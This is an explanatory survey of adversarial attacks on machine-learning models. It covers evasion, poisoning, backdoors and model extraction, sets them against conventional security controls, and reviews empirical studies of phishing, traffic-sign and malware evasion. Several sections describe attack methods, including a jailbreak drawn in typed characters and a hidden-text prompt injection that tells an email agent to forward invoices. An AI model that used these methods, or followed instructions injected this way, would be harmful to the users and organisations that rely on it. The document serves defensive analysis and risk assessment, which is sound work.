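# Adversarial attacks on machine learning: how real the risk is, and when ordinary security controls are the better defence

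## Attacks on models and the two ways of defending against them

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A spam filter, for instance, is trained by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until they separate known junk mail from ordinary mail. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a model fail, or reveal something, through its inputs, its training data or the interface through which people query it. Researchers showed in 2004 that spammers could defeat simple statistical filters by altering their messages, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021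 to July 2024.

An organisation that relies on a model can make the model itself harder to fool, or it can add conventional controls, which are security measures that leave the model unchanged, such as passwords, limited permissions and human checks. It can do both, but the two approaches compete for the same budget and have different weaknesses.

### The attacks

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with phrases from office mail so that the filter scores it as ordinary. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. If a filter learns from the messages that users mark "not spam", a spammer can open a few hundred accounts and mark their own advertisements that way. A backdoor is a subtler kind of poisoning, in which the model works normally except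 on inputs containing a pattern that the attacker planted in training, such as a square of white pixels.

Other attackers try to steal a model or information about the data it was trained on. In model extraction, they copy a model's abilities or parameters by querying it, as when a rival sends a great many sentences to a paid translation service and trains a competing system on the replies. Inversion recovers information about the training data from a model's outputs or parameters. Someone who can query a hospital's diagnostic model, for example, might work out whether a neighbour's record was in its training data. Some writers use "inversion" for both attacks, although extraction deprives the company of its investment while inversion exposes the people in the data.

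Language models brought two further attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which the user draws a forbidden word in typed characters, and a chatbot that refuses the plain word answers the drawing. Prompt injection works through instructions hidden in text that a language model reads as data but then follows. Picture an assistant that sorts someone's email, and an incoming message with a line in white type telling it to forward the latest invoices to a stranger. An assistant like this is an agent, a language model that can take actions through tools such as email, files or a browser. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection. (Vassilev and colleagues use the term more widely, and call the hidden-text kind "indirect" prompt injection.)

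What an attacker can achieve also depends on what they can see. White-box access is full knowledge of the model, including its design and parameters. Black-box access is only the ability to send inputs and see outputs, which any customer of an online service has. Grey-box access is anything in between. For example, the attacker may have guessed which public image model a company started from, but not how the company adjusted it afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues treat white-box attacks mainly as a way of testing the worst case, and black-box attacks as the practical ones. Black-box attackers can vary an input and watch how the answer changes, and recent methods of this sort often succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries. They can also build a substitute model, use their full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and try that attack on the real target.

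### The standard definition of evasion

Most of the research on evasion uses one formal definition. Let x be an input, say a photograph stored as a list of numbers, let y be its correct label, and let f be the model. An evasion attack is a change δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The first condition means that the model gets the altered photograph wrong. The second keeps the change small. The p-norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon), the attacker's budget, is the largest size allowed. With p = 2, the size is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the altered photograph. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number in the list. Much of the field's work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with p = ∞ and a budget of 8/255. This means that each colour value, on a scale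 from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 steps, which people often cannot see.

An attacker with white-box access needs little ingenuity to find such a change. A standard attack starts from a random change within the budget and computes the gradient, which is the direction to shift the colour values to raise the model's error fastest. It then shifts every value slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

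The definition is convenient to compute with, but it describes a real attack incompletely. It does not include the attacker's motive, so any wrong answer counts, whether or not anyone could profit from it. It also leaves out how many attempts the attacker makes, what they cost, and what the surrounding system does with the wrong answer. It requires the change to be small, although a criminal may not need it to be. A phisher can crop or blur a bank's logo heavily, as long as the victim still recognises it. In other fields the definition is too loose, since someone who alters a malicious program must end up with one that still runs.

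### Making the model harder to fool

Model robustness is the degree to which the model itself keeps giving correct or permitted outputs under attack. The most studied way to raise it is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model throughout its training and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

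min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. The inner part is the attack: hold the parameters fixed and find the change that hurts most. The outer part is the defence: adjust the parameters so that even this worst change hurts less. Training alternates between the two.

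Because of this alternation, a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times the computing resources of an ordinary one. Good results also require larger models and far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images.

A second drawback of robust models is that they are less accurate for honest users, even when nobody is attacking. Ordinary models use many weak statistical cues that help predict the label but that a tiny change can disrupt, and a robust model has to give these up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture existed, the robust versions were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark.

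Robust accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so testers run a set of strong attacks, commonly a package of four called AutoAttack, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may turn up later (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). The better attack is often an adaptive one, designed with knowledge of the defence in place. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that one team tested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and found that adaptive attacks could break them all. Adversarial training has held up better than other defences, but a model trained to withstand one type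 of change gains little protection against another.

The public leaderboard RobustBench tracks the results. The CIFAR figures below come from its tables as of April 2026, and the ImageNet row comes from Bunzel.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary model | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
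| CIFAR-10, leaderboard's best (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), leaderboard's best (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, half the budget), leaderboard's best (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure probably overstates robustness because it rests on AutoAttack alone. When testers ran stronger attacks on a CIFAR-10 model built by the same method, its score fell from 75.28% to 73.10%. The accuracy column can also understate the gap between defended and ordinary models. The defended model's 93.68% is close to the ordinary model's 94.78%, but the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet.

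Bunzel also found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024. More computing power alone is unlikely to raise robust accuracy much. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from the trend across their own models that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and they estimate that getting there would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures had changed so much that people no longer agreed with the original label. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the rest. The images that an ordinary network classifies as "cat" with high confidence spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions in which a CIFAR-10 picture can vary, while real photographs of cats occupy about 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat.

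### Protecting the system around it

Conventional controls do nothing for the model's judgement. They limit who can reach it and how much follows from its mistakes.

Authentication makes people prove who they are before they get access, with a password, a cryptographic key or a credit card at sign-up. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) suggests setting this barrier high enough that getting past it takes more effort or carries more risk than attacking the model. Authentication does not stop a paying customer who turns hostile. Rate limits, which cap the number of queries an account may send, work against attacks that need many attempts, but not against a jailbreak that works the first time. A cap of 100 a day stretches a 1,000-query search over ten days, unless the attacker can open ten accounts, so the cap depends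 on authentication to stop one person from opening many accounts.

Least privilege is the rule that every user, program and model gets only the permissions its task requires. An email assistant that can read messages but not send them cannot forward an invoice, whatever instructions it reads. It also cannot reply to messages, and the rule typically limits useful functions in this way. Isolation keeps the parts of a system separate, so that a break-in at one does not spread to the rest. A company might keep its archive of trusted training data on a machine with no network connection, or run an agent in a sealed-off environment where it can access only copies of files.

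A cryptographic signature is a short code that a file's owner computes from the file with a secret key. If anyone later alters the file, the signature check fails. Raff and colleagues propose signing each training example together with its label, so that nobody can change either one without being detected. The signature cannot show that the example was trustworthy when it was signed.

Logging records who did what, and monitoring searches that record for anything odd. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation customer who appears to live in France but queries many language pairs, none of which include French. This might be a sign that the customer is copying the service. Both controls tend to work after an attack has begun, so their value depends on how fast somebody acts on the warning.

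In human review, a person makes the doubtful or high-stakes decisions. Vassilev and colleagues mention a commercial phishing detector that sends security analysts the cases it scores as uncertain. Reviewers can also check a random sample of all the model's decisions, which lets the organisation estimate its attack rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. But people are slow and expensive, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless cases in a row may well approve the harmful one.

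### Secure systems and robust models

For budgeting, risk is likelihood times loss. Suppose a retailer estimates that its refund model has a 5% chance of being successfully attacked each year, and that an attack would cost $400,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. A defence that cuts the chance to 1% reduces the expected loss by $16,000, leaving a residual risk of $4,000. That defence is well worth buying at $5,000 a year, but not at $30,000. Few organisations know their own likelihood of attack with any confidence, which is a problem for all such calculations.

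A system with a robust model can still be insecure, because robust accuracy measures neither how likely an attack is nor how much loss it would cause. Raff and colleagues describe a facial recognition service whose misconfigured web server let anyone download its training data and code. A more robust model would have left both just as exposed. It could have helped only afterwards, if someone used the downloaded files to plan white-box attacks.

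A company might forecast next month's warehouse stock with an ordinary neural network trained on its own records. The network's robust accuracy may well be zero, but no outsider can send it inputs or see its forecasts, and an employee with access to it could do more harm by editing the stock orders directly. Making the network robust would cost money, probably reduce its accuracy, and barely reduce the company's expected losses from attacks. Robustness would matter more if the company started feeding it customer reviews, because outsiders could then write part of its input.

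Most real systems lie between these two, with a model that outsiders can reach and some controls already around it. Research on the attacks is of limited help in deciding what to add, because most of it studies a neural network on its own, as Evtimov, Cui and colleagues observe in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model. Whether they are right depends on the application and on which of the two defences removes more expected loss for what it costs. That comparison has to include the honest customers a robust model misjudges, as well as the friction and staff time that controls require.

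## When an attack shown in research is a threat in practice

Some published attacks on machine learning models succeed nine times in ten. That rate measures how often a model errs when someone with particular knowledge and access attacks it. To estimate how likely it is to be attacked, a company would also have to know whether anyone has that knowledge and access, and a reason to use them.

### What a threat model has to state

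A threat model fills these gaps by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities, strategy and budget. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge patients' pain from their facial expressions. The attacker's goal is to get a high pain score and be prescribed drugs to use or resell. The attacker knows little about the model, because outsiders cannot query it and can only guess which of the many ways of classifying pain it uses. One strategy is to collect photographs of faces, train a substitute model, and hope that an attack on the substitute also works on the hospital's model. The budget is a single attempt, because a failure may alert the hospital.

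The example's weak point is what it assumes the attacker can do. Richards and colleagues let the attacker adjust the pixels of the image, but a patient in a waiting room controls only their own face. The patient could also grimace, which requires no machine learning.

The threat model has to cover the whole system as well, since a wrong answer does no harm until somebody or something acts on it. A nurse may look at the patient too, and the pharmacy may have a record of last week's prescription. Roughly,

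chance of harm = P(someone tries) × P(their input reaches the model) × P(the model errs) × P(nothing later catches the error),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If half of all attempts reach the model, the model errs on 90% of those, and staff catch four errors in five, then 9% of attempts succeed. Most research on evasion measures only the 90%.

### Small changes and knocked-over stop signs

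*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by how much freedom they have over the input.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can see the difference | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirate who crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match |
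| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A banned visitor who disguises their face while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief trying to open a stolen phone's face lock |

The standard definition of evasion, with its budget ε, comes closest to the top row. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty recent papers that use this definition, but no compelling example of a real product whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change. Subtlety often helps the attacker, because an attack that nobody notices is easier to deny and may keep working for longer. But an attacker who cannot make a subtle change can make an obvious one, or start from a different picture.

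The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but the shift usually counts as a large change because it alters so many pixel values.

The stop sign attack was perhaps the most common justification for research on defences. Researchers had shown that stickers on a stop sign could make an image model misread it, which suggested a way to crash self-driving cars. Making such stickers takes expertise, and they may not work on whichever car comes by. A vandal could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and from any angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in storms, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones. The measures that let it do so also limit the harm stickers can cause.

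Defences built for small changes may do nothing against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by altering only the background of each picture. The digits stayed legible, and the attack succeeded every time. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, used no inside information about the model and found an error within six queries half the time.

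An attacker who needs a model to make just one mistake may not have to alter any inputs. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that recognises hot dogs, fooled it with a granola bar and with a dachshund in a costume. Anyone can submit ordinary inputs like these until a model gets one wrong, and this is easier against adversarially trained models because they are less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Six tests for a reported attack

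Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks, most of them from a public list of real-world cases, and drew up six reasons to doubt that a reported attack is a serious danger. As questions, they are:

1. Could the attacker reach the same goal more easily in another way?
2. Would the attack, even if it worked, fail to give the attacker what they want?
3. Could measures outside machine learning largely prevent it?
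4. Did researchers test it only on curated data, without the rest of the system?
5. If they tested it in realistic conditions, is it unclear who would do the same with malice?
6. Did an outsider report the weakness to the owner, who then acted on it, with no confirmed criminal use?

Some of these answers matter more than others. An easier route to the same goal, or an attack that leaves the attacker no better off, is usually enough to set a threat aside. The existence of a cheap conventional remedy is not enough, because somebody still has to install it. In one Chinese case, criminals obtained $77 million by fooling a tax office's face recognition with deepfakes. Raff and colleagues' only objection is that better identity checks would have largely prevented the fraud, but the criminals already had the money. If an attack has been tried only in the laboratory, the question stays open, because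 the attack might or might not work on a full system. A weakness that an outsider has found in a live product is closer to evidence of a threat than to a reason for doubt, and Raff and colleagues accept that criminals would have the ability and a motive to exploit it.

Komkov and Petiushko proposed an adversarial hat, which has a distorted pattern printed on paper and stuck to the front to hinder face recognition systems from identifying the wearer. They did not test it within a full security system, and in their own results it works much less well on recognition models other than the one they targeted. An operator could also crop the pattern out of the picture. The main problem is that a conspicuous sticker is little help to someone who wants to pass unrecognised. It attracts the attention of any guards who are watching, and if nobody is watching, a scarf or mask would hide the face with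 less effort.

An attacker with full knowledge of a diagnostic model could change a medical scan so that the model reports cancer where there is none or misses a real tumour. This attack is unlikely in practice because there is an easier alternative. Raff and colleagues point out that getting at the scan and changing it unnoticed takes considerably more effort than changing the patient's record, which achieves the same result. A more robust model would leave the record exposed, whereas access controls and logs can protect both the record and the scan.

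That conclusion applies to an intruder and might not hold for a different attacker. Suppose a clinic sends its own scans to an insurer, whose model decides whether to pay for treatment. The clinic can submit scans without breaking in, earns money whenever the model wrongly approves treatment, and cannot edit the insurer's records. Even then, its easiest fraud might be to send a sick patient's scan under a healthy patient's name, which a more robust model would not prevent.

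### How much access attackers have

Many published attacks require the attacker to see or change much of a system or its data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how often that is possible. They compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model extraction and two forms of inversion. Each kind was possible against some of the respondents' systems.

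Only 4.1% of respondents said that outsiders could both obtain the model and send it inputs, as white-box evasion requires, while 34.6% had systems open to black-box evasion. Outsiders could send no queries to 36.5% of the models, fewer than 100 to about 15%, and an unlimited number to about another 15%. Only 4.8% of respondents set the limit between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that 8 of the 11 black-box evasion attacks in the comparison needed.

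This mismatch matters less than it seems to, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a model that allows a million. The categories for 1,000 queries or more add up to about 24% of respondents, and that many queries is enough for nearly all of those attacks. Grosse and colleagues also advise against basing a security assessment on the current query limit, since a company can easily change it.

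Poisoning research made assumptions more favourable to the attacker. Of 16 papers in one survey, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Yet 71.6% of respondents gave outsiders no access to their training data. Attackers can also tamper with public data before a company collects it, but 30% of respondents used no public data and another 20% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Attackers may do better by tampering with the models that companies build on. Nearly half of the respondents started from somebody else's model and adjusted it, so an attacker who had planted a backdoor in that model would not need to alter their data.

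All these figures are self-reported and cover only the access routes respondents knew about. They also measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

An attacker who cannot query the target has to rely on a substitute model. Richards and colleagues argue that earlier experiments made this look too easy, because researchers had trained the substitute on the same data and classes as the target. They trained pairs of image models that had from a few to all of their classes in common, and that shared from none to all of the training images within those classes. They then measured how much an attack built on one model lowered the accuracy of the other. Raff and colleagues summarise the result as a success rate of 33% or lower, against 100% for white-box attacks. Edward Raff is an author of both papers. The 33% is approximate, since at least one combination reached 35%.

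The success of attacks was also hard to predict. On one image dataset, it tended to rise as the two models shared fewer classes, and it varied most between runs when they shared few. Adversarial training did not help either. When Richards and colleagues used it on both models, the target was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than a normally trained one.

An unpredictable one-in-three chance of success may deter an attacker who gets only one attempt, but it is unlikely to deter a fraudster with many stolen accounts, because three independent attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success. Richards and colleagues also reduced the uncertainty by modifying the attack to repeatedly hide a random selection of the substitute model's classes and average the resulting changes, so that it does not depend on a class the target may lack. Both attackers and defenders can then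 estimate a minimum success rate in advance.

### Getting past people and the rest of the system

A phishing page that evades a detector still has to fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested whether such pages do, with 470 participants in the United States. They built a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, then altered pages to get past it by adding typing errors, a row of small images at the foot, a new background, or a password box that displays the password. Half of the participants judged a mix of genuine and ordinary phishing pages, and the other half judged a mix of genuine and adversarial pages, some of which criminals had made and slipped past a commercial detector.

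Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 62% of the adversarial ones. Among the adversarial pages, they recognised 85% of those with typing errors and 63% of those made by criminals. The rates for the other three laboratory alterations were between 50% and 56%, not statistically different from the rate for ordinary phishing. Only 3 of the 89 comments analysed on pages with a new background mentioned the background, although a new background changes far more of the picture than a misspelt word does. Under a budget that counts changed pixels, the less noticeable alteration would therefore count as the larger one.

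Typing errors make a phishing page fool fewer of the people who see it, but they may still gain the phisher more victims overall by getting pages past the detector. Suppose 1,000 people each follow a link to an ordinary phishing page. The detector blocks 980 of the pages, and the other 20 fool about half of their visitors, which makes 10 victims. If all 1,000 pages instead contain typing errors that defeat the detector, 15% of the visitors fall for them, which makes 150 victims. Both totals would probably be higher in real life, because the study's participants knew they were looking for phishing.

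Other parts of a system can also weaken an attack on its model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four recent car models past stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs with stickers designed to hide the signs from the cars' recognition systems. They reproduced three published attacks and built each on two substitute models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute, sign and car, three times each.

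Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition, and both worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to unfamiliar models. The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, so they do not cover ordinary traffic.

Part of the explanation may be memory. Three of the four cars could detect a sign for one second and retain it for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work throughout the approach. To make the car register a fake sign, an attack has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability x in each of m separate moments, then

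chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 3% and the chance of planting one is 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to published attacks on research models. The success rate of one hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model. A fake-sign attack reached a success rate of 64.2% on models the attacker had not seen, but the tests on real cars covered only hiding.

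Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled has it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported consistent success against a commercial car in real driving conditions. The danger seems to depend heavily on the car, so a manufacturer has to test its own system rather than rely on an average from published research.

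### When to assume the worst

Many security engineers would object to basing defences on what attackers probably cannot do. Attackers learn and secrets leak, so a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail without warning. Cryptographers therefore assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key.

The face recognition company whose server exposed its training data and code could suddenly have faced white-box attackers. Outsiders could take apart the antivirus product that Cylance sold to home users and learn which pieces of text made a malicious file look harmless. Raff and colleagues regard robust machine learning as one of the only workable remedies in that case. They also expect that if a company improves only its standard security, attacking its models will eventually become the easiest route, and they recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

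These are good reasons to assume the worst when testing a defence. Anyone who claims that a model withstands evasion should give testers full knowledge of the model, because adaptive attacks have broken many defences that looked sound at first. It also makes sense to assume the worst when designing a product that attackers can take home and study, or that its maker cannot quickly replace.

A company need not budget as if the white-box success rate were the likelihood of attack. Cryptographers can readily assume the worst, since a strong cipher often takes about as little computing as a weak one, but a robust model misjudges more honest users every day. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but disagreed with part of it, thought that ordinary test accuracy was a poor guide to security, because attackers look for errors that are easy to find and repeat. But he also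 thought it unrealistic, in most cases, to assume that an attacker is never present or always present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a robust model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs.

The usual white-box test is also not a true worst case, because it gives the attacker complete knowledge of the model but allows only changes within the small budget ε. The vandal with the bag knows nothing about the model and has no such limit. A company planning for the worst case therefore has to consider everything an attacker could know or change.

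## What attackers actually do

The attackers companies catch mostly use simple methods. They blur a logo, disguise a file with free software, or break in through a supplier's product. Many security practitioners therefore see little need to make their models more robust.

Their doubts concern computed attacks, in which an algorithm searches for a way to evade a model, either by following the model's gradient or by sending it many queries and comparing the answers. A phisher who gets past a detector by blurring a logo on a hunch has not used a computed attack.

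### The argument from cheaper routes

The case for giving robust models a low priority goes like this:

1. Attackers take the cheapest route to what they want.
2. For most goals, some route is cheaper than a computed attack on a model.
3. A model that withstands computed attacks does not close the cheaper routes.
4. So making models withstand computed attacks prevents little of the harm that attackers do now.

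The claim that attackers prefer cheap methods assumes that they weigh costs against profits, as a business would. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2023) apply this reasoning to phishing. Most phishing attempts fail, and even if a page gets past a detector, the person who sees it may not type in a password. A phisher therefore has little reason to spend much on evading the detector. The reasoning applies less well to spy agencies, which may pay a great deal to stay unnoticed, and to hobbyists who break models for fun.

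Computing time may be a small part of an attack's cost. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes a practitioner who thinks the expensive part is the engineering, not calculating the change to an input. Someone has to build a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common mark for defenders to recognise.

Whether robustness stops the easy attacks depends on what developers make the model robust to. Training against tiny pixel changes probably does little about a blurred logo and does nothing about a stolen password. Training on blurred logos might well stop the phisher who blurs them. So the argument counts against the kind of robustness that most research measures, but not against every improvement to a model.

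### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether real attackers compute gradients. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found none caused by a computed attack. Then they asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this type works. The detector compares a web page's appearance with the genuine sites of well-known brands. It treats an identical page as harmless at this stage, though other checks may follow. Otherwise, it classifies a page with a strong resemblance as phishing, because somebody is probably imitating the brand, and one with a weak resemblance as an unrelated site. Pages in between go into a queue for security analysts. A phisher's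 page therefore has to look enough like the brand's site to convince a person, but not so much like it that the detector flags it.

In July 2022, the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers attributed most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. In a small subset of the remaining pages, they found tricks that phishers have used for decades, such as cropping or blurring a company's logo. They found no evidence that anyone had used gradients.

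This sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss computed attacks that worked well. Those attacks would have made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would never have entered the queue.

Simple tricks can fool people too. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most participants easily recognised some of the pages as phishing, but the well-made ones deceived most participants, including IT experts.

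Facebook's spam detection is a harder target than a single model. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describe four layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as an account that sends many variants of a message to see what gets through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Spammers get no immediate verdict and may not know that a model is involved, so it is hard for them to find a way past it by comparing responses. Only a small share of malicious actions gets past all the layers, and those take great effort, though on a service of Facebook's size that share can still be a lot of spam.

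Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a contest in which the attackers could query the model. In the 2021 anti-phishing challenge of MLSEC, a competition in evading security models, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing and web pages.

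Among the leading teams, the winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first. Researchers commonly measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. The winners' attack used fewer queries, but a criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's. Because contestants play for points, the results don't show which method would take criminals the least effort, but they do show that people with the right expertise can beat a detector without computing gradients.

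Researchers may also have made computed attacks look easier than they are. Some papers report that black-box attacks on image models succeed more than 95% of the time. Wu (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, ran such attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than the papers had suggested. Wu attributes the overestimates to several common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks.

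Few researchers have estimated what an attack costs in money. Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of those, 78 considered only deep learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, counting only expenses, and none measured the attacker's labour.

The lack of price data weakens both sides of the dispute. Nobody can tell from the research whether a published attack would be profitable. The practitioners have no price comparison either, and infer that computed attacks are more expensive from seeing attackers do other things.

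### Disguising malware by packing it

Packing is an easier alternative to computed attacks for malware authors. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine that restores it in memory when someone runs it. The program runs as before, but a scanner that reads the stored file finds mostly scrambled data. Free packers are easy to find. Legitimate developers also use packers, to shrink their programs or hinder copying, so an antivirus product cannot simply block every packed file.

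A computed attack on a malware detector takes more work than packing. The attacker has to decide which bytes to change, make sure the program still runs, and test the result against the detector or a substitute for it. Packing may take a single command, and it can also hide a program from scanners that use no machine learning. Making a model withstand a few altered bytes does little to protect it against packing, which changes nearly the whole file. Antivirus makers respond by unpacking files, or by running them in isolation and watching what they do.

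Attackers who avoid gradients may still run computed attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the version that does best against the detector, and repeats. The attacker needs enough chances to see how the detector responds, but doesn't need calculus or the model's parameters. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper could therefore be literally true even if some attackers run computed attacks.

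### Putting a price on evasion

Two lines of phishing research have tried to account for the resources an attack requires. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) examines changes that require few resources from a phisher who controls only the website and cannot see inside the detector. The researchers built 18 detectors and tested each against 12 evasion attacks. The realistic attacks lowered detection by 3% to 10%, and some detectors showed no significant loss against the most realistic ones.

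A drop of this size can let many more phishing pages through. If a detector catches 95 of every 100 pages, a 3% to 10% drop reduces that to between about 85 and 92, so the number it misses rises from 5 to between 8 and 15. The phisher may triple the yield of a campaign with very little work.

Stronger attacks did far more damage. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, the same team combined changes to the website with changes to the numbers that the detector computes from it, and in the worst case detection fell from 95% to zero. But altering those numbers directly requires access to the detector's internal data processing, and an attacker with that access may have more valuable uses for it than hiding a phishing page.

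Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, put a number on the cheapest evasion for each page. They call it the minimal evasion cost:

MEC(x) = the smallest C(x → x′) for which f(x′) = legitimate.

Here x is a phishing page that the detector f has caught, x′ is an altered version, and C is the phisher's total cost for the alterations. The detector uses 30 features of a site, each rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate, and the phisher tries to improve these ratings.

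| Kind of feature | From suspicious to neutral | From suspicious to legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, such as links or the security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Registration length or search-engine listing | 3 | 6 |
| Domain age, traffic or other infrastructure | 4 | 8 |

A change the phisher can make within a day counts as one unit, and a change that takes several weeks counts as four. The researchers chose these values themselves, so the order matters more than the exact numbers.

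Take a fake bank page with suspicious links, no valid certificate and a domain registered yesterday. Suppose the detector would accept the page if the phisher did any one of these things:

- obtain a proper certificate, which costs 2
- make both the links and the domain's age look neutral, which costs 1 + 4 = 5
- make the domain look long established, which costs 8

The minimal evasion cost is 2. If the developers retrain the detector so that evading it takes neutral links as well as a certificate, the cost rises to 3, which might delay the phisher by a day. A detector that looked only at the domain's age would raise the cost to at least 4, which means weeks of waiting. Few phishers would wait that long, since half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours, according to earlier research that Allagan and colleagues cite. But it would also block honest businesses that had just opened.

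Allagan and colleagues calculated this cost for 300 phishing pages that four ordinary types of detector had all caught. The detectors were between 92.7% and 96.5% accurate on ordinary test data. For each detector, the median minimal evasion cost was 2, the price of a certificate in the example. Between 82% and 96% of the changes in these lowest-cost evasions were to three surface features.

Switching to features that are expensive to fake helped only if the developers removed all the cheap ones. One detector relied mainly on infrastructure but still used the certificate, and its median stayed at 2. When the researchers assumed phishers could never make their infrastructure look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of pages could not get past some of the detectors built this way within the budget. The median for the rest did not change.

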